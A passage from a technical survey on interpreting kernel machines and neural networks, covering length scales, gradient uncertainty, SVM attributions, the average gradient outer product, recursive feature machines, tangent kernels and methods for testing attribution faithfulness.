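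Johnson and colleagues applied these maps to satellite-based data on Europe in 2010, when drought and heat hit Russia. In one experiment, Gaussian processes predicted plant productivity at one location from its neighbours. Widening the window from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 locations raised R² only from 0.93 to 0.95, but sensitivity spread from small clusters to larger areas. They take this as a sign that larger windows capture smoother regions better. However, neighbouring locations have very similar values, so a model could divide its sensitivity among them in many ways and predict equally well.

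In the second, more useful experiment, an SVM classified locations in Eastern Europe as in drought or not from plant productivity and soil moisture. It was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for always answering "no drought". Sensitivity was highest near the Caspian Sea, where the two classes overlapped. The drought labels came from a disaster database that records deaths, people affected and calls for aid, so a location could count as in drought even if its plants and soil looked normal. Johnson and colleagues suspect that such labels made classification harder for the SVM.

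### Why length scales are poor importance scores

As ℓ_j grows, differences in input j matter less and less to the similarity, until the prediction no longer depends on that input. This suggests using 1/ℓ_j as an importance score, which costs nothing extra because training has to choose the length scales anyway. It chooses the ones that maximise

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + λI| − (N/2) log 2π

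The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises flexibility. A short length scale for a useless input adds flexibility without improving the fit, so training lengthens it.

The idea came from neural networks. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) reports that David MacKay gave the weights leaving each input their own penalty and won a 1993 energy-forecasting contest with roughly 150 entrants. Radford Neal then extended the idea to kernels by showing that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the number of neurons grows. In Cai's demonstration with 120 data points, the relevant input got a length scale of about 1.7 and the useless one got about 140.

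Length scales are therefore good for identifying inputs that have no effect, but much less reliable for ranking the others. Under a Gaussian process prior with this kernel, the expected squared slope in the direction of input j is σ_f²/ℓ_j². So 1/ℓ_j is a typical slope divided by the typical size of the function, a kind of sensitivity. An input can have a high sensitivity but contribute little to the variance of the predictions, as in the earlier example with a rapid sine wave. A model needs a short length scale to fit such rapid changes, so 1/ℓ_j can overstate the input's importance in the same way.

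*Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) reports this pattern in simulations where every input contributed the same variance. Averaged over 200 datasets, short length scales indicated nonlinear effects rather than high relevance. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) adds that the data determine only the ratios between the length scales and σ_f, which makes the scores noisier.

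Neither paper objects to separate length scales as a way to improve the fit. But *Learning Structures in Earth Observation Data with Gaussian Processes* (2020) recommends them for analysing what a model has learned, and Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, suggest using them to find the patient characteristics with the most impact. A doctor who followed that advice could overlook a risk factor simply because its effect is linear. (Recursive feature machines, covered in the next section, replace the separate length scales with a full matrix.)

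### How certain is the slope?

A Gaussian process also gives a margin of error for its own derivatives. Its values at any set of points are jointly normal, and a derivative is a limit of differences between such values, so the slope is normal too. If g is the list of kernel derivatives at x, one for each training case, then for the Gaussian kernel with σ_f = 1

slope = gᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

variance of the slope = 2γ − gᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹g

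The term 2γ is the variance before any data, and the second term is how much the data reduce it. In the two-case example, with λ = 0.5, the variance at x = 0.5 is 2 − 1.07 = 0.93. The slope there is 2.34 with a standard deviation of 0.96, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.2.

At x = 5, far from both training cases, the slope is almost zero, so a saliency map would show the input as irrelevant there. But the slope's standard deviation is 1.41, as high as it was before training, so the slope is close to zero only because the model has no data nearby. An ordinary network's derivative has no standard deviation to show this. The intervals assume that the kernel, its length scales and the noise level are right, and the formula leaves out the uncertainty from errors in any of these.

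### Marginal effects in political science

Political scientists usually want to know how an outcome depends on each variable, and linear regression gives them one coefficient per variable. *Kernel Regularized Least Squares* (Hainmueller and Hazlett, 2013) proposes kernel ridge regression as a more flexible alternative with a similar interpretation. The method, KRLS, computes the derivative of the predicted outcome with respect to each variable at every data point, along with standard errors. Each variable's average derivative plays the role of its regression coefficient.

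These derivatives depend on the penalty, however. In the two-case example, the slope at 0.5 is 4.18 without a penalty, 2.34 with λ = 0.5, and 0.47 with λ = 5. A small average effect in KRLS may therefore mean that the variable matters little or that the penalty was strong.

The original method was also slow. Chang and Goplerud (2023), in *Generalized Kernel Regularized Least Squares*, note that its computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of observations, so 10,000 observations could take hours. Their version builds the kernel from a random sample of the data and takes about six seconds for 10,000 observations with two variables, or two minutes for 100,000. They used it to reanalyse about 30,000 observations from a study of how political affirmative action affects development in India. They had to fit the model 10 to 15 times to correct for the penalty's bias, which still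 took only a few minutes.

Chang and Goplerud also found that the original standard errors were less reliable than ones they derived by treating the weights as random. Their faster method weakens the explanation by example, because the sum covers only the sampled cases even though all the cases helped determine the weights.

### Finding the boundary of a support vector machine

For classification, the slope of f can give the wrong direction to the decision boundary. Suppose the two-case model classifies by the sign of f, so that the boundary lies at x ≈ 0.15 and everything above it is positive. At x = 2, raising x moves the case away from the boundary, but the slope of −1.40 suggests the opposite. The slope is negative only because similarity to the training case at 1 fades as x moves away from it.

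Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, solve this by rewriting the SVM as a small neural network with exactly the same boundary. Leaving out the SVM's constant, the output of this network is

g(x) = (1/γ) · ln(P / N)

where P is the total pull of the positive support vectors (the sum of weight times similarity) and N is the size of the total pull of the negative ones. For the two-case model, this is ln(2e^(−(x−1)²) / e^(−x²)) = 2x − 0.31. The function is zero at the same boundary, and its slope is 2 everywhere.

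They then divide g(x) among the inputs with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes about as much computation as two predictions. A setting between 0 and 1 moves the reference point from the origin to the midpoint between opposing support vectors. In the example, this lowers the attribution at x = 2 from 4 to 3, so the attribution depends on the choice of baseline here as well.

Bley and colleagues compared methods by removing inputs in order of their attributions and recording how soon the predicted class changed. Their method came first or second on 8 of 11 datasets for SVMs. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no useful gradient, a similar method came first on 9 of 11. The squared gradient did worst on 9 of the 11 SVM datasets, perhaps partly because squaring hides whether an input is evidence for or against a class. The comparison with SHAP and integrated gradients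 is less conclusive, since SHAP used only 10 orderings per prediction and integrated gradients only 10 steps.

Applied to 4,894 white wines, the method showed that the SVM predicted higher quality for wines with moderate amounts of sugar, except in wines high in chloride, where more sugar always lowered the predicted quality.

### Splitting a classifier into single effects and interactions

Attributions explain one prediction at a time. To describe a whole SVM, Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, use kernels built from a finite set of polynomials. The fitted function, apart from its constant, is then exactly

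f(x) = Σ c_k · p_k(x)

where each polynomial p_k involves a known set of inputs. The squares of the coefficients add up to the squared size of f, which is the quantity the SVM penalises. Grouping them shows how much of that total comes from single inputs, pairs and larger groups.

They tested this on artificial datasets with two inputs. When the true class depended on the product of the inputs, 99.8 per cent of the total came from the pair. When it depended on a curve in one input plus a line in the other, 99.6 per cent came from single inputs. But when the true rule was a linear sum, 18.6 per cent of the fitted SVM's total still came from the pair, so the method describes the model and not necessarily the process that generated the data.

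The result on medical data is harder to use. The SVM classified 310 patients' spines as normal or abnormal from six measurements, with a test accuracy of 83.5 per cent. Single inputs accounted for 6 per cent of the total, pairs for 13 per cent, and groups of three or more for 80 per cent. We know exactly how the model's complexity is distributed, but few people could picture the combined effect of three or more measurements.

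These shares are also Sobol indices, calculated as if the inputs were independent and followed the distribution that defines the polynomials. The six measurements in this data are not independent, because pelvic incidence is by geometry the sum of pelvic tilt and sacral slope.

*Partial Responses* (Walters, 2025) describes an earlier approach by Van Belle and colleagues that approximates an SVM with plots of single inputs and pairs of inputs. Walters warns that the plots are unreliable when they leave out a large part of the model, as they would for the spine classifier.

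### Are kernel methods easier to explain than networks?

Bektaş and Gönen argue that kernel methods are a more transparent alternative to deep networks in medicine, partly because an analyst can give each source of information its own kernel and learn a weight for each one. In one cancer study they cite, each kernel covered the genes of one biological pathway. The model predicted tumour volume at least as well as alternatives such as random forests while using far fewer genes, and its weights showed which pathways it relied on. The weights could be interpreted this way because the researchers had chosen meaningful groups of genes in advance, whereas a single Gaussian kernel over all the genes would not have separated them into such groups.

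Other researchers are less convinced. Walters treats SVMs as black boxes alongside neural networks, and Johnson and colleagues say that kernel methods in general still have that reputation. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many features that nobody computes, so there is no list of coefficients to read. The sum over training cases is explicit, but with 10,000 cases each prediction has up to 10,000 terms, many of them small and of opposite signs.

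A similarity score can also be hard to interpret. If a lender's model scores an applicant as similar to someone who defaulted, the applicant will want to know how they are similar. The Gaussian kernel combines all the differences between them into one distance, so answering that question requires a second explanation in terms of the inputs.

The chain rule gives exact derivatives for neural networks too, so having a formula for the derivative is less of an advantage for kernel methods than it seems. A network needs only one backward pass, however many cases it was trained on, while a kernel method must sum a term for every training case with a nonzero weight. The full matrix of similarities for 100,000 cases has 10 billion entries, which take up about 80 gigabytes in double precision. Sampling the data avoids building the full matrix but loses part of the link to individual cases.

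The stronger arguments for kernel methods are that they link each prediction to past cases and give a margin of error for each slope. Both features are most useful with a few hundred cases and a handful of meaningful inputs. A doctor could then look up the most influential past patients and see which effects are uncertain. With 100,000 cases or with raw pixels as inputs, a kernel method is about as hard to interpret as a neural network, and analysts have to rely on the same sensitivities and attributions.

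## Do neural networks and kernel machines rely on the same input directions?

A kernel method and a neural network trained on the same data often make similar predictions. Both have input gradients, so we can check whether they also respond to the same changes in the inputs. We need to compare combinations of inputs as well as single inputs, because a model may respond mainly to a combination such as income minus spending. Such a combination is a *direction*, a list of amounts by which the inputs change together.

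### The average gradient outer product

Write ∇f(x_i) for the input gradient at data point i, as a column of numbers. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) is the matrix

M = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

The entry in row j and column k is the average product of the slopes for inputs j and k. The diagonal entries are the mean squared sensitivities. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the two slopes tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs.

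The lender's network has the gradient (−5, 2) for the poorer group and (0, 2) for the better-paid group. Averaging the two outer products gives, with each row in its own brackets,

M = [12.5, −5] [−5, 4]

For a direction z of length 1, zᵀMz is the average squared slope in that direction. As Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) explain in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, this average is largest along the top eigenvector of M. For the lender, that eigenvector is (0.91, −0.42), with an average squared slope of 14.8, compared with 1.7 in the perpendicular direction. The score is therefore most sensitive to changes in which spending falls by about 460 dollars for every 1,000-dollar rise in income.

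The matrix M can reveal a combination of inputs or miss it completely. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs. The function (x₁ + x₂)²/2 has slope x₁ + x₂ in each input, and the average square of this slope is 2, so every entry of M is 2. The direction (1, 1) has eigenvalue 4, and (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0 because raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

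The function x₁ · x₂ has slope x₂ in x₁ and slope x₁ in x₂. The average squares of these slopes are 1 and their average product is 0, so M is the identity matrix. Every direction has the same average squared slope, and we can't tell from M that the effect of each input depends on the other.

| Function | AGOP | Does one input's effect depend on the other? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | [1, 1] [1, 1] | No |
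| (x₁ + x₂)²/2 | [2, 2] [2, 2] | Yes |
| x₁ · x₂ | [1, 0] [0, 1] | Yes |
| (x₁² + x₂²)/2 | [1, 0] [0, 1] | No |

Off-diagonal entries show which inputs a model combines into one direction, but not whether those inputs interact. Measuring interactions requires second derivatives or finite changes to the inputs.

### The match with first-layer weights

A network's first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁. Changing the input by z changes this product by W₁z, which has squared length zᵀW₁ᵀW₁z. So W₁ᵀW₁ measures how strongly the first layer responds to each input direction, while the AGOP measures how strongly the network's output responds. The two could be very different, because later layers can discard much of the first layer's output.

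Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that training makes the two matrices proportional. They extend this claim to every layer, using the gradient with respect to that layer's input, and call the claim the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess).

They trained networks to recognise attributes in photographs of celebrities. The correlation between the entries of the two matrices was 0.970 for neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for five o'clock shadow and 0.998 for smiling. Across 121 smaller classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. In those tasks, they started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing, which favours a match.

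The AGOP also revealed a network that relied on the wrong part of the face. The network detected lipstick with 90.8 per cent accuracy, but its AGOP was largest around the eyes. Replacing everybody's lips with those of one person lowered the accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2. Both tests used unrealistic faces, so the difference between them is good evidence that the network relied on the eyes.

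### What is proved and what is observed

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the match only for simplified cases, such as a network trained on one example with its first layer starting at zero, or a network whose later layers stay random. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) proves a related alignment in specific high-dimensional settings.

Tansley and colleagues prove an exact version for networks with L layers and no activation functions:

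W₁ᵀW₁ = M^(1/L)

This assumes very small training steps and starting weights that are balanced between layers. With a penalty on large weights, other starting points approach the same result. A chain of L single weights, all equal to w, shows where the power 1/L comes from. The slope of the chain is w^L, so M is w^(2L), and the square of the first weight, w², is M^(1/L). For real networks, researchers have to choose the power. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) uses 1/2 and describes the similarity as typically high but below 1.

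In a network with activation functions, W₁ᵀW₁ may not be proportional to any power of M, even when the network computes the target function exactly. Tansley and colleagues use the function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. A network with two neurons computes it exactly, and W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity. Each slope is 1 for half the inputs and both are 1 for a quarter, so M is [0.5, 0.25] [0.25, 0.5], and no power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. The correlation between the entries of the two matrices is still 1, because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change the correlation. A high correlation is therefore weaker evidence of proportionality than it may seem, although such a coincidence is less likely in a matrix with millions of entries.

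Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a relation that must hold when training with a weight penalty λ has settled. The derivative of the total loss with respect to W is then zero. Multiplying that equation by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(Nλ)) Σ (∇ℓ_i) h_iᵀ

where h_i is the layer's input for case i and ∇ℓ_i is the derivative of that case's loss with respect to h_i. For some kernels, the AGOP and this formula have the same structure and differ only in how they weight pairs of training cases, which helps explain why the AGOP usually works.

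They also built a dataset on which the AGOP does not match WᵀW. The output is 0.02 · x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 cases lie at (1, 1, 0, 0). There, the slopes for x₃ and x₄ are zero, so the AGOP reflects almost only x₁ and x₂. But the weights mostly represent x₃ and x₄, whose product has a coefficient 50 times as large. The similarity between the AGOP and WᵀW was below 0.07, compared with 0.994 for the new formula. However, the new formula matches poorly for most of training, and it requires the training labels, which an outside analyst may not have.

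So training often produces this match but doesn't guarantee it. In UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn*, co-author Mikhail Belkin says only that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks select what to pay attention to.

### Recursive feature machines

An ordinary kernel gives every direction the same importance unless somebody changes the distance it uses. A *recursive feature machine* (RFM) learns that distance from the AGOP:

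1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. Fit a kernel regression with the kernel exp(−γ · √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))).
3. Compute the fitted function's input gradient at every training case, and replace M with the AGOP or a power of it, such as its square root.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually up to ten times, and keep the version that predicts best on held-out data.

For (x₁ + x₂)²/2, every entry of M is 2, so the squared distance between two cases becomes 2 · (difference in x₁ + difference in x₂)². Cases with the same sum now count as identical, which reduces the problem to one dimension. Giving each input its own length scale can't do this, because it only stretches or shrinks the original axes. For x₁ · x₂, the AGOP is the identity, so the update changes nothing.

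Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the top eigenvector of M in an RFM with the top eigenvector of W₁ᵀW₁ in a network on 12 celebrity-photo tasks, and found a correlation above 0.99 in every task. This is the most direct evidence that the two kinds of model rely on the same directions, though it covers only the leading direction in each task. Similar accuracy would not be enough to show this because, as Tansley and colleagues point out, adding a small, rapid wave to a function barely changes its predictions but can dominate its AGOP, as the sine wave in the earlier example dominated the mean squared derivative.

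On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.8 per cent for the same kernel without the learned matrix and 79.4 per cent for neural networks.

An RFM's first round can find the right directions while its predictions are still poor. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, for inputs that are −1 or 1 and an outcome that is a polynomial in a few directions. With d inputs and a polynomial of degree 4, kernel regression needs on the order of d⁴ cases to predict well. If the terms up to degree 2 involve all the relevant directions, the AGOP finds those directions with somewhat more than d² cases. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, predicting well takes about 100 million cases, while finding the directions takes somewhat more than 10,000. Later rounds can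 then fit the remaining terms in far fewer dimensions.

Researchers also use RFMs to monitor and steer AI models, as *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) notes. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses RFMs to predict from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B whether a text contains a hallucination. Combining RFMs from all layers gave 93.8 per cent accuracy on the HaluEval benchmark, compared with 65.2 per cent for GPT-4o acting as a judge. But logistic regression on the same activations reached 93.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from access to the activations.

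### xRFM on tabular data

A single matrix describes the whole dataset, which is a problem when different inputs matter for different groups. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) address this by dividing the data first. They fit an RFM for one round on a sample, take the top eigenvector of its AGOP, and split the cases at the median along that direction. They repeat this until each group has at most about 60,000 cases, then train a separate RFM on each group.

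They demonstrate this on a function that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. An ordinary RFM would mark all seven inputs as relevant. xRFM split on x₀ and then identified the three relevant inputs in each half.

The main comparison was against 31 other methods on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets. The methods included boosted decision trees such as XGBoost and CatBoost, tuned neural networks, and TabPFN-v2, a transformer pretrained for tabular data.

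| Benchmark | Datasets | xRFM on regression | xRFM on classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALENT | 100 regression, 200 classification | First | Third |
| TabArena-Lite | 13 regression, 38 classification | In the top three | Competitive |
| Meta-test, largest datasets | 17 in total | First | Second |

For California house prices, the largest diagonal entry of the kernel model's AGOP was for longitude. This is plausible because, at a fixed latitude, moving west means moving towards the coast. The network that Pizarroso and colleagues trained on California prices was also most sensitive to location. For predicting an area's dominant tree species, the leading inputs were elevation, distance to roads and distance to places where fires had started.

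For New York taxi tips, the matrices differed between groups of rides. Pickup location mattered much more in one group than in another. The fare code and a transit tax had slopes of opposite sign in one group but not in two others. A single global matrix would have averaged these differences away.

The breast cancer result needs more caution. The number of concave points on the cell outlines had the largest diagonal entry, which agrees with medical research. In the top eigenvector, the variability of the cells' compactness had the largest weight, with the opposite sign to concavity. From this, Beaglehole and colleagues suggest that benign cells are less uniform in compactness than malignant ones. But a slope describes how the model's output changes when one measurement changes and the others stay fixed. Many of these measurements are strongly correlated, so the sign may not match the actual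 difference between benign and malignant cells. Beaglehole and colleagues also say that researchers still need to compare the AGOP with Shapley values and other importance scores.

### Where the kernel version falls behind

The agreement between networks and RFMs weakens when the training data are corrupted. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) tested both on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 61. With clean data, both learned the task perfectly from half of the possible pairs.

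Pasternak then made up to 32 per cent of the training answers wrong. The networks stayed above 80 per cent accuracy on the test pairs, but the RFMs' accuracy collapsed, leaving a gap of up to 68 points. To find the cause, Pasternak fitted a kernel regression on the first-layer outputs of a network. When that network had been trained at 16 per cent noise, the regression was almost perfect at every noise level. The kernel could therefore cope with wrong answers when it had good features, and the RFMs failed because of the features they learned through the AGOP.

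The RFMs also did worse when Pasternak drew the training pairs at random with repetition. The drop depended mainly on how many different pairs were left, since repeated pairs added almost nothing.

The proposed repair multiplies the training answers by the inverse of the kernel matrix before fitting, averages M over recent rounds, and raises the ridge penalty from 0.00001 to 0.01. When the data contained wrong answers, the repair closed 64 per cent of the gap to the networks on average. In a third test, which encoded each number by its remainders after division by several smaller numbers, the repaired version beat the networks in five of six comparisons.

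We can't tell from these results which change helped. A stronger penalty is a standard way to stop a kernel method from fitting wrong answers, and the original RFM's penalty was a thousand times smaller. Pasternak also notes that nobody has shown the repair works outside mathematical tasks.

### Is every network a kernel machine?

An older line of theory connects networks to kernels through gradients with respect to the weights. When training corrects the prediction for case x_i, it changes the weights, which also changes the prediction for any other case x. The size of that side effect depends on the *tangent kernel*:

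K_t(x, x_i) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x_i)

where both gradients use the weights at time t. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, adds up these effects over the whole of training:

1. With very small steps, the weights move at the rate −∇_w L, where L is the total loss.
2. By the chain rule, the prediction for x changes at the rate −Σ L′_i · K_t(x, x_i), where L′_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction for case i.
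3. Integrating from the start of training to the end gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ a_i(x) · K(x, x_i)

Here f₀ is the untrained network and K is the *path kernel*, the integral of the tangent kernel over training. Each a_i(x) is an average of −L′_i, weighted by the tangent kernel.

The formula resembles the sum over training cases in the representer theorem, and Domingos argues that it makes deep networks much easier to interpret. But as Domingos acknowledges, the weight a_i(x) changes with the case being predicted, whereas each training case in an ordinary kernel machine has a fixed weight.

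When a network is extremely wide, each weight moves so little that the tangent kernel stays the same throughout training, and the network behaves like kernel regression with a kernel fixed in advance. This special case is called the *neural tangent kernel*. In *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel*, Chen, He and Su (2020) show that this kernel is limited because it ignores the labels. Pictures of a dog on a chair and a dog on a bench should count as similar when the task is to distinguish dogs from cats, but as different when it is to distinguish chairs from benches. A kernel that ignores the labels can't do both. They cite an experiment on the CIFAR-10 images in which a real network reached 75.6 per cent accuracy and its tangent kernel 64.1 per cent. Their own label-aware kernels improved on the fixed kernel by one to two points.

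A real network's tangent kernel changes during training. For example, the network f(x) = w₁w₂x has the tangent kernel (w₁² + w₂²) · x · x′. Suppose training ends with f(x) = x. If both weights start at 0.1, they both end at 1, and the factor in brackets grows from 0.02 to 2. If the weights start at 2 and 0, they end at about 2.06 and 0.49, and the factor grows only from 4 to about 4.5. The two trained networks compute the same function but have different path kernels.

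The order of training also affects which training cases get credit for a prediction. Suppose f(x) = wx, w starts at 0, and there are two training cases, x = 1 with outcome 1 and x = 2 with outcome 2. Training on the first case until it fits gives w = 1. This leaves no error to correct on the second case, so the first case gets credit for every prediction. Training on the second case first produces the same network but gives the second case all the credit, so nobody could tell from the finished network which case the credit belongs to.

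The input gradient and the AGOP need only the trained function and some data, whereas the path kernel needs a record of the weights throughout training. For a model with a billion weights, comparing two cases means multiplying two lists of a billion numbers at every training step. The result measures how similar the cases are but doesn't show which inputs make them similar, so, like an ordinary kernel's similarity scores, it still has to be explained in terms of the inputs.

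## How can an attribution be checked?

An attribution, unlike a prediction, cannot be checked against a recorded outcome. A lender can wait to see whether a customer defaults, but there is no record of how much the customer's income contributed to the prediction. Producing one would require knowing what the network computes, which is what the attribution was meant to reveal. Sarpong and Commey add that there is usually no single correct attribution, because each method defines a contribution differently.

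An attribution map can look convincing just because it traces the outline of an object, whatever the network relied on. Yet people often judge attributions by how they look. Researchers almost always do so in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a picture, according to *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026).

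The alternative is to test what should follow if an attribution is right. For example, removing a highly ranked input should change the prediction, and scrambling the network's weights should change the attribution.

### Deleting and restoring inputs

To draw a *deletion curve*, an analyst replaces the highest-ranked inputs with a reference value, a few at a time, and records the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the ranking. An *insertion curve* starts from the reference values and restores the highest-ranked inputs first, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly. The area under each curve gives a single score.

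Sakib and colleagues use a one-step version for segmentation:

deletion drop = (s(x) − s(x without the top pixels)) / s(x)

Here *s* is the average probability that the network gives the correct class across the object. The top pixels are the 20 per cent of the object with the highest attributions, and the test replaces them with a mean value.

For text, the usual pair of measures is *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. If R is the set of top-ranked words and p is the probability of the original prediction, then

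comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. The two can conflict when inputs can substitute for each other, as in the earlier example, max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1). An explanation that selects only one input has an ideal sufficiency score of 0, because keeping that input alone preserves the output. But its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible score here, because removing that input changes nothing.

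The deletion and insertion tests also favoured different methods in the segmentation benchmark. Occlusion with a grid of squares did best on deletion, which is unsurprising because occlusion measures almost the same thing as that test. A variant of Grad-CAM did best on insertion, a test that tends to favour broad maps.

The result of a deletion test depends on the reference value, just as an attribution depends on its baseline. For the lender's applicant, a ranking that puts income first looks right if the test replaces income with the average of 4. The same ranking looks wrong if the test replaces income with 5, because the prediction doesn't change. Deletion also creates the unrealistic cases discussed earlier, so a large drop may only mean that the network handles strange inputs badly.

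### Infidelity

Deletion curves depend only on the order of the inputs. *Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests the size of the scores. The analyst shifts the inputs by random amounts I and compares the actual change in the output with the change that the attribution predicts:

infidelity = E[ ( Σ I_j φ_j − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Here φ_j is the score for input j per unit of change, and lower values are better.

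For the applicant, the gradient is 0 for income and 2 for spending. The integrated gradients are −5 and +2, and dividing each by the applicant's distance from the average customer on that feature gives −2.5 and +2 per thousand dollars.

| Shift | Actual change | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income lower by 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Income lower by 2 and spending lower by 1 | −3 | +2 | −3 |

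The gradient is exact for the small shift but badly wrong for the large one. Integrated gradients is exact for the large shift because that shift leads to its baseline, and completeness guarantees that the attributions sum to the resulting change in output. Which method appears more accurate therefore depends largely on the shifts the analyst chooses.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether attributions depend on what a network has learned (*Sanity checks for saliency maps*, 2018). They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the resulting attribution maps with the original. They also compared maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in both tests must mostly reflect the image or the network's architecture.

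*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) summarizes this and related work. It reports that the plain gradient passed but that three other methods failed: gradient times input, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero during the backward pass. The first two probably failed because they multiply by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a baseline such as black, so the shapes in the picture show through even when the weights are random.

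If an attribution map passes the test of changing when the network's weights change, that is only weak evidence that the map is right. Gradient maps turned upside down would also pass.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the test on newer networks. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the maps that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave for the trained and fully randomised networks had a rank correlation of 0.45, the highest of any method tested. The paper also compares the backward calculations themselves, treating each as a random walk from the output to the pixels and measuring how much the walks in two networks overlap. By this measure, the trained and randomised networks differed almost as much as two fully random ones, even where their maps looked alike. The calculation therefore depends on the learned weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the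 method adds up all the paths into one number per pixel, so the map that people use still fails the test.

### Removing and retraining

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove and retrain*, or ROAR, to deal with the strange inputs that deletion creates:

1. Train a network and compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Blank out the highest-ranked pixels in each image.
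3. Train a new network of the same design on the blanked images, and measure its accuracy on the blanked test images.

The new network was trained on blanked images, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information. Shah and colleagues report that several methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

However, ROAR measures the information in the data, which may differ from what the original network used. The lender's network relies on income, but retraining without it doesn't raise the error, so income would score as worthless under ROAR. The shape of the blanked area can also reveal the correct label. For example, if the blanked pixels form the shape of a cat, the new network can learn to recognise that shape.

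### Do large gradients mark the informative pixels?

Shah and colleagues wanted to test the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more. This requires comparing high-ranked pixels with low-ranked ones, which ROAR doesn't do. Their version, *DiffROAR*, keeps a fraction k of the pixels and blanks the rest:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy after retraining on the top k − accuracy after retraining on the bottom k

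A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the low-ranked pixels were more informative. Each curve covers ten values of k below 100 per cent, averaged over five runs, so it required retraining about a hundred networks.

| Images | Network | Score for the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Two hidden layers | Positive for every k below 100% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Two hidden layers | No better than random for most k |
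| Objects (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| Objects (ImageNet-10) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% |

The results were much better after *adversarial training*, in which the network trains on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. On all four datasets, the gradients of these networks generally ranked informative pixels higher. On house numbers, with 10 per cent of the pixels kept, these networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary network.

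Nobody knows for certain which pixels are informative in real photographs, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. The digit is at the top in half of the images. The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

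Even so, the gradients of the ordinary networks were large in both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks were large only around the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected *feature leakage*, in which the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients marked only the digit.

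A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Suppose each case has ten inputs. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every case correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five inputs, whichever one carries the signal. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the same gradient pattern while separating the classes by the largest possible margin. When they trained ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on this data, the gradients were equally large for all five inputs, but adversarially trained networks had large gradients only for the input that carried the signal.

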